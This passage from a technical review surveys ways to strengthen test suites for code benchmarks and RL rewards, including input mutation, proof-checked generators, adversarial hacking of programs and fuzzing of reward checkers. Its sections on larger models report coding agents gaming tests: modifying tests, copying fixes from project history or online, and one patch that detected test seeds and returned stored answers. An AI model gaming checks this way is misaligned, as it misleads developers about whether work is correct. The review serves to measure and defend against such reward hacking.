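On programs by people, HardTests had almost no advantage in precision. One likely reason is that only 14.9% of the incorrect human programs were too slow, compared with 30.0% of the models' incorrect programs. The audit by Shi and colleagues, which removed invalid inputs first, also found little advantage:

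| Dataset | Valid inputs before removal | Wrong programs accepted, one right answer | Wrong programs accepted, several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 23.7% | 22.3% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| HardTests | 97.3% | 20.8% | 24.6% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 14.3% | 16.0% |

HardTests and CodeContests+ both use generator programs and have far more valid inputs than CodeContests, but only CodeContests+ caught clearly more wrong programs than CodeContests did. A generator can produce a large, valid input that still fails to trigger a program's bug. HardTests also has fewer tests per problem than CodeContests, which puts generators at a disadvantage in the comparison.

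*HARDTESTGEN* describes 46% of the programs that pass CodeContests as correct but too slow. However, that figure in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* includes the 4% that were wrong.

### Proving that a generator makes only valid inputs

A validator checks inputs after a generator produces them. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a proof about the generator. Its benchmark contains 1,006 contest problems in Rust, each with a formal precondition that defines which inputs are valid.

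A language model writes a generator together with a proof that every output satisfies the precondition. The researchers run the generator only after Verus, a proof checker, accepts the proof. For a problem that needs a sorted list, the generator might start with one number and produce each later number by adding zero or a positive amount to the previous one. The proof would show that no number can be smaller than the one before it, whatever random values the generator draws.

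Some generators make random inputs, while others aim at likely mistakes, such as poor handling of duplicates or boundary values. Some insert, remove or swap items while keeping a list sorted, which is a form of mutation that guarantees valid inputs. Together, the generators produced an average of 246 tests per problem, which ran 99.6% of the lines in the reference solutions. Line coverage is weak evidence that a suite will catch new errors, for the reasons given above.

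The proof also relies on a correct precondition. Two experts reviewed each precondition, disagreed on 13 of the 1,006, and found that all 13 needed correction. The method also excludes many problems because Verus supports only part of Rust. Xie and colleagues discarded 69% of the LeetCode problems they screened, many because the problems needed unsupported features or complex data structures.

### Searching for inputs that break a particular program

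On Codeforces, contestants can "hack" another person's program by submitting an input that makes it fail. Shi and colleagues automated this in CodeHacker. They collected about 6,000 programs that the CodeContests+ tests accepted but the contest site had rejected.

A language model reads one of these programs and looks for a weakness. It can run the program on small inputs and use Python to calculate, for example, how many steps the worst case would take. It then writes a generator for an input that should cause a failure. An attack succeeds if a validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it correctly and the target program fails. If the attack does not succeed, the model can use the result to try again, up to five times.

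Some attacks would be hard to find without reading the program. For example, some programs compare long strings by reducing each to a number, called a hash, and treating the strings as equal if their hashes match. With a billion possible hashes, two different random strings have a one-in-a-billion chance of having the same hash, so ordinary tests would almost never reveal the error. But 37,000 random strings form about 680 million pairs, which gives roughly an even chance of finding a match. CodeHacker searches for matching pairs using the target program's own hash. This attack applied to only about 0.4% of the programs, but it broke all of those.

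The success rate depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the target programs, GPT-5-Mini 51.4% and Qwen3-32B 23.6%. DeepSeek's rate fell to 23.8% with its reasoning mode off. GPT-5-Mini's rate fell from 51.4% to 46.6% without repeated attempts, but only to 49.9% without the separate code-analysis step.

Adding the successful inputs to CodeContests+ reduced the share of wrong programs accepted from 14.3% to 3.7% on problems with one right answer, and from 16.0% to 4.0% on other problems. The share of correct programs accepted fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. These results may overstate the improvement because the wrong programs in the evaluation seem to include ones that CodeHacker attacked.

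The added tests also caught errors in new programs, though the effect was smaller. Pass@1 fell from 83.3% to 81.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 51.0% to 47.5% for Qwen3-32B without reasoning.

Shi and colleagues already knew from the contest site's verdicts that every target program was wrong. Without those verdicts, a failed attack could mean either that the program was correct or that the model had missed the error.

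### Strengthening tests for large software projects

Mutating input values is harder when a task involves a whole software project. A test might have to start a server, change its configuration, send it several requests and check the responses. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks from 29 projects averaging 2.4 million lines of code. In each task, an AI agent has to implement a proposed change, such as replacing Python's parser.

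The researchers strengthened the tests by creating incorrect versions of the reference solutions. They altered the proposal, for example by removing a feature or changing a required value, and had a model change the reference solution to match. They kept the resulting program, called a program mutant, only if it still passed the project's existing regression tests. The original tests for the proposed changes caught 1,031 of the 1,688 program mutants, or 61%.

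Two coding agents then wrote tests for the surviving mutants. Each new test had to pass on the reference solution and fail on the mutant it targeted. It also had to use the project's public interface, so it would not reject a correct solution with a different internal structure. The researchers added 622 of these tests, and another 132 for tasks where the original tests ran fewer than half of the reference solution's lines. The enlarged suites caught 1,620 program mutants, or 96%.

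The 96% is not a fair estimate of how many new errors the tests would catch, because Peng and colleagues measured it on the same mutants they had used to write the tests. The 754 added tests caught 589 more mutants, fewer than one per test. Writing tests for some of the mutants and measuring how many of the others they catch would give a better estimate.

Coding agents do much worse when they do not know which errors to target. In *TESTSUITEBENCH*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a complete test suite for each of 165 applications from its specification. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught only 55.5% of the program mutants, although 96% of its tests were valid. Its suites cost $10.56 each, while GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1% of the mutants at $2.18 per suite. The suites often omitted the combinations of inputs needed to expose an error.

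### How the approaches compare with mutation

| Approach | Validity | Reach | Cost | Dependence on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation in EvalPlus | Depends on the input contract | Mostly inputs close to the seeds | Low once the contract exists | Low, for the initial seeds |
| Coverage feedback in DIFUZZI | High, but only by a weak check | Code in the two programs | Up to a minute per pair | Moderate, for the converter |
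| Generator programs | 97% to nearly 100% in the audit | Large inputs and foreseen special cases | $0.23 per problem for HardTests | High, for generators and usually validators |
| Generators with proofs | Guaranteed if the precondition is right | Similar, on supported problems | Expert review of every problem | High, for generators and proofs |
| Adversarial search | Checked for each input | Errors in known wrong programs | Up to five attempts per program | Very high |
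| Tests aimed at program mutants | Each test must pass on the reference | Errors similar to the mutants | A set of mutants and new tests for each task | Very high |

No study has compared all of these on the same problems with the same number of tests, so the table doesn't show which catches the most errors for a given budget. Mutation takes the least work to make many inputs for simple tasks, and can find errors that nobody thought of. Generator programs are the better starting point for problems with strict input rules or tight time limits. Adversarial search makes most sense once an evaluator has wrong programs that pass the existing tests.

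Mutation can also start from a generator's output. In the problem with the row of squares, mutation would almost never turn a short list into 100,000 descending heights, but it could modify such a list once a generator had produced it. Adding 1 to a height in the middle makes it equal to the one before, which the rules allow, so the mutated input still exposes the slow program. *HARDTESTGEN* proposes but does not test a related combination, in which a model would write mutation rules for each problem and give them to a fuzzer such as AFL++.

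## Uses in model training, code repair and correctness estimates

Developers also run test suites on a model's programs during training and reward the model when its programs pass. A weak suite can then train the model to write incorrect programs, in addition to inflating its score. Mutated inputs are useful even without a reference solution. For instance, they can reveal crashes for a model to repair.

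### How tests become a reward

Reinforcement learning for code often compares each program's reward with the average for several attempts at the same task, as in the CodeContests+ experiment. GRPO, a common method of this kind, makes programs with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for HumanEval task 58, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. Two are correct, two make ChatGPT's mistake of converting the sorted result to a set, and four fail every test. The table gives each program's reward minus the group's average.

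| Programs | Original tests | With [6, 8, 1] as both lists added |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Two with the set conversion | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Four that fail every test | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Training with the original tests encourages the faulty conversion exactly as much as correct code each time the task recurs.

Random mistakes by the checker do less damage. If 10% of its verdicts were wrong at random, a wrong program would receive an average reward of 0.1 and a correct one 0.9, so training would still favor the correct program over many attempts. Zhang cites research in which random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little harm to training.

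If the tests always pass a particular wrong program, the error does not average out over training. In *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) built such systematic errors into arithmetic tasks. Some models stopped improving too early and others collapsed, depending on which wrong answers the checker accepted.

### MBPP against MBPP+ as a training reward

Zhang measured how false positives in an existing test suite affect training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 MBPP tasks with two different rewards, one based on the original tests and the other on the much larger set of extra tests in MBPP+. The tasks, training settings and amount of computing were the same for both. Each version ran for 400 training steps with each of five random seeds. Zhang fixed the main comparison in advance, including the acceptable loss of up to 1.5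 percentage points.

The extra tests replaced the original ones, so a program could earn the second reward while failing an original test. This happened in only about 1% of rewards.

Zhang then tested the trained models on 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval+ tasks, again using only the extra tests. The models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on average, with an upper bound of 0.75 points at 95% confidence, well inside the margin.

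The experiment can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of the average gain from training. Both versions improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+.

The rewards differed much more than the held-out scores. About 59% of programs earned the reward with the original tests and 50% with the extra ones, a gap of 8.37 points. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the version trained with the original tests was clearly better. In the comparison of CodeContests with CodeContests+ as training data, better tests also brought only small gains.

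### Were the rewarded programs really wrong?

In the runs with the original tests, 2,821 programs earned the reward but failed the extra tests. Zhang classified all of them under written rules and confirmed errors in 1,342, or 47.57%. The other failures had four kinds of cause: wrong expected outputs, inputs that broke the task's contract, behavior that the description left open, and time limits. These are examples from five tasks:

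| MBPP task | Problem with the extra tests | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 806, longest run of capital letters | A bug in the reference solution makes 48 of 102 expected outputs wrong | Five programs also failed sound tests and counted as wrong |
| 267, a sum of squares | Three inputs are decimal numbers, but the contract requires a whole number | None of 97 programs counted as wrong |
| 639, removing names that start with a lowercase letter | The reference solution adds a condition that the description does not mention | None of 73 programs counted as wrong |
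| 771, balanced brackets | The description does not say whether an empty string is balanced | 21 of 81 programs counted as wrong |
| 781 | Large inputs make correct but slow programs time out | 2 of 78 programs counted as wrong |

The tests for task 806 expect 0 for the string "Aaa", although it contains a run of one capital letter, so every correct program fails.

The 47.57% figure has a wide 95% interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because a few tasks produced many of the programs. Earlier versions of the rules gave 69% and then 60%. The figure fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests, and further checking could lower it again. At 47.57%, about 7% of all rewards went to programs with a confirmed error.

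The audit also affects how to interpret the 0.20-point gap, because it shows that the experiment compared a reward that accepts wrong programs with one that accepts fewer of them but rejects some correct ones. The harm from rejecting correct programs may have partly offset the benefit of accepting fewer wrong ones, so a suite without either fault might have helped more than MBPP+ did.

### Why the false positives did little damage

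Zhang argues that training selected for errors the model already made rather than teaching it new ones. One test covered 11 tasks where the same wrong outputs kept earning rewards. On 9 of them, those outputs were at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained model's. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests also stayed close to 15% throughout training.

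The reward sometimes pushed training toward wrong code. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so those groups contained no better program to reward.

The short training may be another reason. The published totals imply about 6,400 programs per run, so the model saw each task roughly three times and wrote eight programs each time. That gave it little chance to learn which wrong program a task's tests accept. Zhang doubled the training to 800 steps for two other models, with three seeds each, and again saw no growth in the false positives. But for one of the two models, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase.

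The original experiment had also been repeated with those two models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For both, the upper bound on the overall held-out gap was below 1.5 points, although Llama's result on the MBPP tasks alone was too uncertain to rule out a larger loss. Zhang confirmed errors in 45% of DeepSeek's false positives and, in a less thorough audit, 63% of Llama's.

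Developers can predict before training which tasks are most prone to false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained Qwen model and measured what share of those that passed MBPP failed MBPP+. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewards that were false positives during training. Repairing the test suites of 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

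### Larger models and longer tasks

Zhang's models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and MBPP programs are only a few lines long. Larger models that work as agents, with access to files and the internet, can pass tests in ways these small models could not.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes agents that modify the tests, search a project's history for the solution or look up the original fix online. In its training data, attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. More test inputs would not prevent this copying, because a copied fix is correct. The Qwen Team instead monitored the agent's actions and used a model to filter out training tasks whose instructions were unclear or did not match their tests. With both measures, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench,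 a benchmark of real software issues, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

Wrong programs can also enter training data that developers select by running tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined patches from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tasks' tests. For each task, a language model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the patch's results with those of the reference fix.

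Of 873 patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the task. Most of these differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and a second reviewer's verdicts gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked the labels, but some errors are blatant. For example, one patch recognized the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table.

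### Fuzzing the reward checker

A reward checker can have bugs even if its test inputs are good. For example, it might accept a program that prints the expected answer but never returns it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes fuzzing the checker before training begins. The checker is then the program under test, and its inputs are answers that a model might give.

Ray built pairs of checkers, one with deliberate bugs and one strict, for arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls and short Python programs. The fuzzer altered answers in ways that should make them wrong, then looked for any that the buggy checker accepted and the strict one rejected.

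The faulty code checker accepted 56% of the wrong programs. Ray then fixed its bugs one at a time. When the checker no longer accepted printed text in place of a returned value, the rate fell to 26%. Adding hidden tests, which the programs could not simply memorize, lowered the rate to zero.

Ray also tried a loop that keeps only the altered programs that pass the faulty checker and fail the strict one, then alters them again. Such programs made up 53% of the altered programs before the loop and all of them after one round. Unlike EvalPlus, the loop can select these programs, because both checkers are available while it runs.

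Ray next simulated training with a simple search that kept and altered the answers with the highest rewards. The average reward reached 0.97 with the faulty arithmetic checker, but only 15% of the answers were correct. With the strict checker, the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of the answers were correct.

These experiments show how quickly a search can find a checker's bugs, but Ray planted most of the bugs and wrote the strict checkers that defined the right verdicts. In a separate test on 20 programs for tasks like those in HumanEval, the faulty checker accepted all 16 wrong programs, while the strict checker rejected all 16. The sample is tiny, and a developer with a new checker would usually have no strict one to compare it with.

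### Estimating errors without a reference solution

When no reference solution exists, an evaluator can compare several programs that a model wrote for the same task. If two of them give different outputs for an input with one right answer, at least one is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) base a measure called incoherence on such disagreements in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*. DIFUZZI instead compares two particular programs, such as an old version and a rewritten one.

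For a given task, let E be the chance that a randomly sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input. Let I be the chance that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. I is the incoherence, and it satisfies

I ≤ 2 × E

Two programs can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Each has probability E of being wrong, so the probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed 2E. Half the incoherence is therefore a lower bound on the error.

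Suppose ten programs run on one input, and seven return 5, two return 6 and one returns 7. If we pick a program at random twice, allowing the same one both times, the outputs match with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. The incoherence on this input, which is the probability that the outputs differ, is therefore 0.46. At least half that share of the programs, or 23%, must be wrong. The method does not assume that the majority is right. The true figure is 30% if the right answer is 5 and 80% if it is 6.

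The bound is no help when all the programs make the same mistake. If all ten return 5 and the right answer is 6, the incoherence is 0 and the error is 100%.

Valentin and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from 16 models and ran them on 1,000 inputs made by type-aware mutation. They used the benchmarks' own tests as seeds to avoid favoring any model. Their mutation rules make bigger changes than those of EvalPlus. A number can change by 1, by 10 or by a random amount, and a string can gain characters it did not already contain.

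On average, the programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks where the model made any error, and on 66% of such HumanEval tasks. The average hides large differences between models, as these HumanEval results show:

| Model | Tasks with errors where programs disagreed | Average error, all tasks | Average error, tasks without disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
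| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 28% | 6.1% | 5.3% |

Agreement among the ten programs is good evidence of correctness for Llama but almost none for Claude 4 Opus, whose average error on tasks without disagreement is nearly the same as on all tasks. The Claude models wrote more consistent programs, so they also repeated the same mistakes more often. If newer models are also this consistent, the method will miss most of their errors.

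Adding programs improved error detection more than adding inputs did. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task detected 40% of the tasks with errors, ten detected 72% and fifty detected 81%. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raised the rate only from 68% to 74%. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased it from 54% to 81%, because the programs became more varied.

A long run of trials without disagreement gives a statistical guarantee only about the incoherence. If 299 independent trials all end in agreement, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the incoherence is at most 1%. For the trials to be independent, each needs two newly sampled programs and a new input. Reusing the same ten programs takes much less computation but weakens the guarantee.

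Valentin and colleagues state that their method never gives a false alarm, since a model's programs can't differ from each other if they always match the reference solution. But this counts any difference from the reference as an error. Their procedure has no input contract to rule out invalid inputs, so two correct programs could give different outputs on one, which would look like an error. Such inputs may be one reason even Claude 4 Opus had an average error of 27% on MBPP.

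**Ranking models.** Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models by how many tasks showed no disagreement. This ranking's correlation with one based on the reference solutions was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. They conclude that incoherence can replace reference solutions for ranking models. That seems too strong for models of similar ability, because a model can move up the ranking by being consistently wrong. On HumanEval, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same average incoherence, about 3.4% and 3.5%, but their average errors were 11.7% and 8.0%.

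### Sending crashes back to the model

An input that makes a program fail can also help a model repair it. Nunez, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSafeCoder*, describe an early system of this kind, meant to make generated code more secure. It uses GPT-4o in three roles:

- A coding agent writes the program.
- A reviewing agent reads it for known types of security flaw and returns comments, for up to four rounds.
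- A fuzzing agent writes initial seeds and changes them by type-aware mutation, for 150 rounds, running the program on the results.

If the program crashes, the coding agent receives the input and the error message and revises the code. The fuzzing agent then runs the new version on the same input.

The researchers tested the system on 121 tasks designed to elicit insecure code, and the fuzzing step led to only five repairs. Missing software packages and restricted permissions stopped many of the programs from running, so the fuzzing agent processed only 65, and 60 of those never crashed. A separate security scanner found flaws in 44 of the 121 final programs, down from 59 when GPT-4o worked alone. Most of that improvement must have come from the reviewing agent, because fuzzing led to so few repairs.

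The system also made some programs worse. GPT-4o alone solved 149 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, and the full system solved 144. Nunez and colleagues do not explain the loss. One possible cause is that the mutation step has no input contract, so the coding agent may have changed correct code to handle inputs that the task does not allow.

Because the fuzzing agent looks only for crashes, it would also miss wrong answers such as those of ChatGPT's program for task 58.

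Later work applies a similar cycle to weak tests. In Rajan's system, a language model writes a test that should reject a known wrong patch. The system first runs the test on the reference fix and requests a new one if the reference fails. The check is essential because 61.9% of the model's tests failed on the reference. For the SWE-agent-LM-32B data, Rajan obtained working tests against 290 of 324 wrong fixes. A repair system for everyday programming would usually have no reference fix to check against.

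### Making training data from mutated inputs

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, use mutated inputs to teach a model what happens when a program runs. A language model writes a short Python program and one input for it, and type-aware mutation based on EvalPlus produces more inputs. The Python interpreter runs the program and records each step. The researchers turn these records into questions, such as which line runs next, what value a variable has and what the program returns.

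Mutation suits this purpose better than it suits benchmark testing. The right answer is whatever the program does, so there is no reference solution that could be wrong. Odd inputs do no harm either, because the program's behavior on them doesn't have to make sense. The researchers discard inputs that cause a crash, take too long or produce a very long output.

This filtering kept 84% of about 240,000 examples with original inputs and 80% of a similar number with mutated inputs, so mutation nearly doubled the usable data. The researchers then ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct ten times on each example and kept the 119,358 that it answered correctly at most three times. The mutated examples were slightly harder on average than the originals.

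The 7-billion-parameter model first learned from worked answers to some of the questions, then from rewards for correct answers about intermediate steps and final outputs. Its average score on tests of execution reasoning rose from 60.8 to 80.8, above the 77.9 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The training also helped the model write code. Tang and colleagues trained it for a second round, using the share of tests passed as the reward, and compared it with a model that had only this second round. The average score on code-writing benchmarks was 57.1 with both rounds and 53.9 with the second alone. On MBPP+, the scores were 75.1 and 72.1, respectively. Removing the step that creates inputs lowered the execution-reasoning scores, but the gain in code writing comes from the whole method, and mutation may account for only a small part of it.
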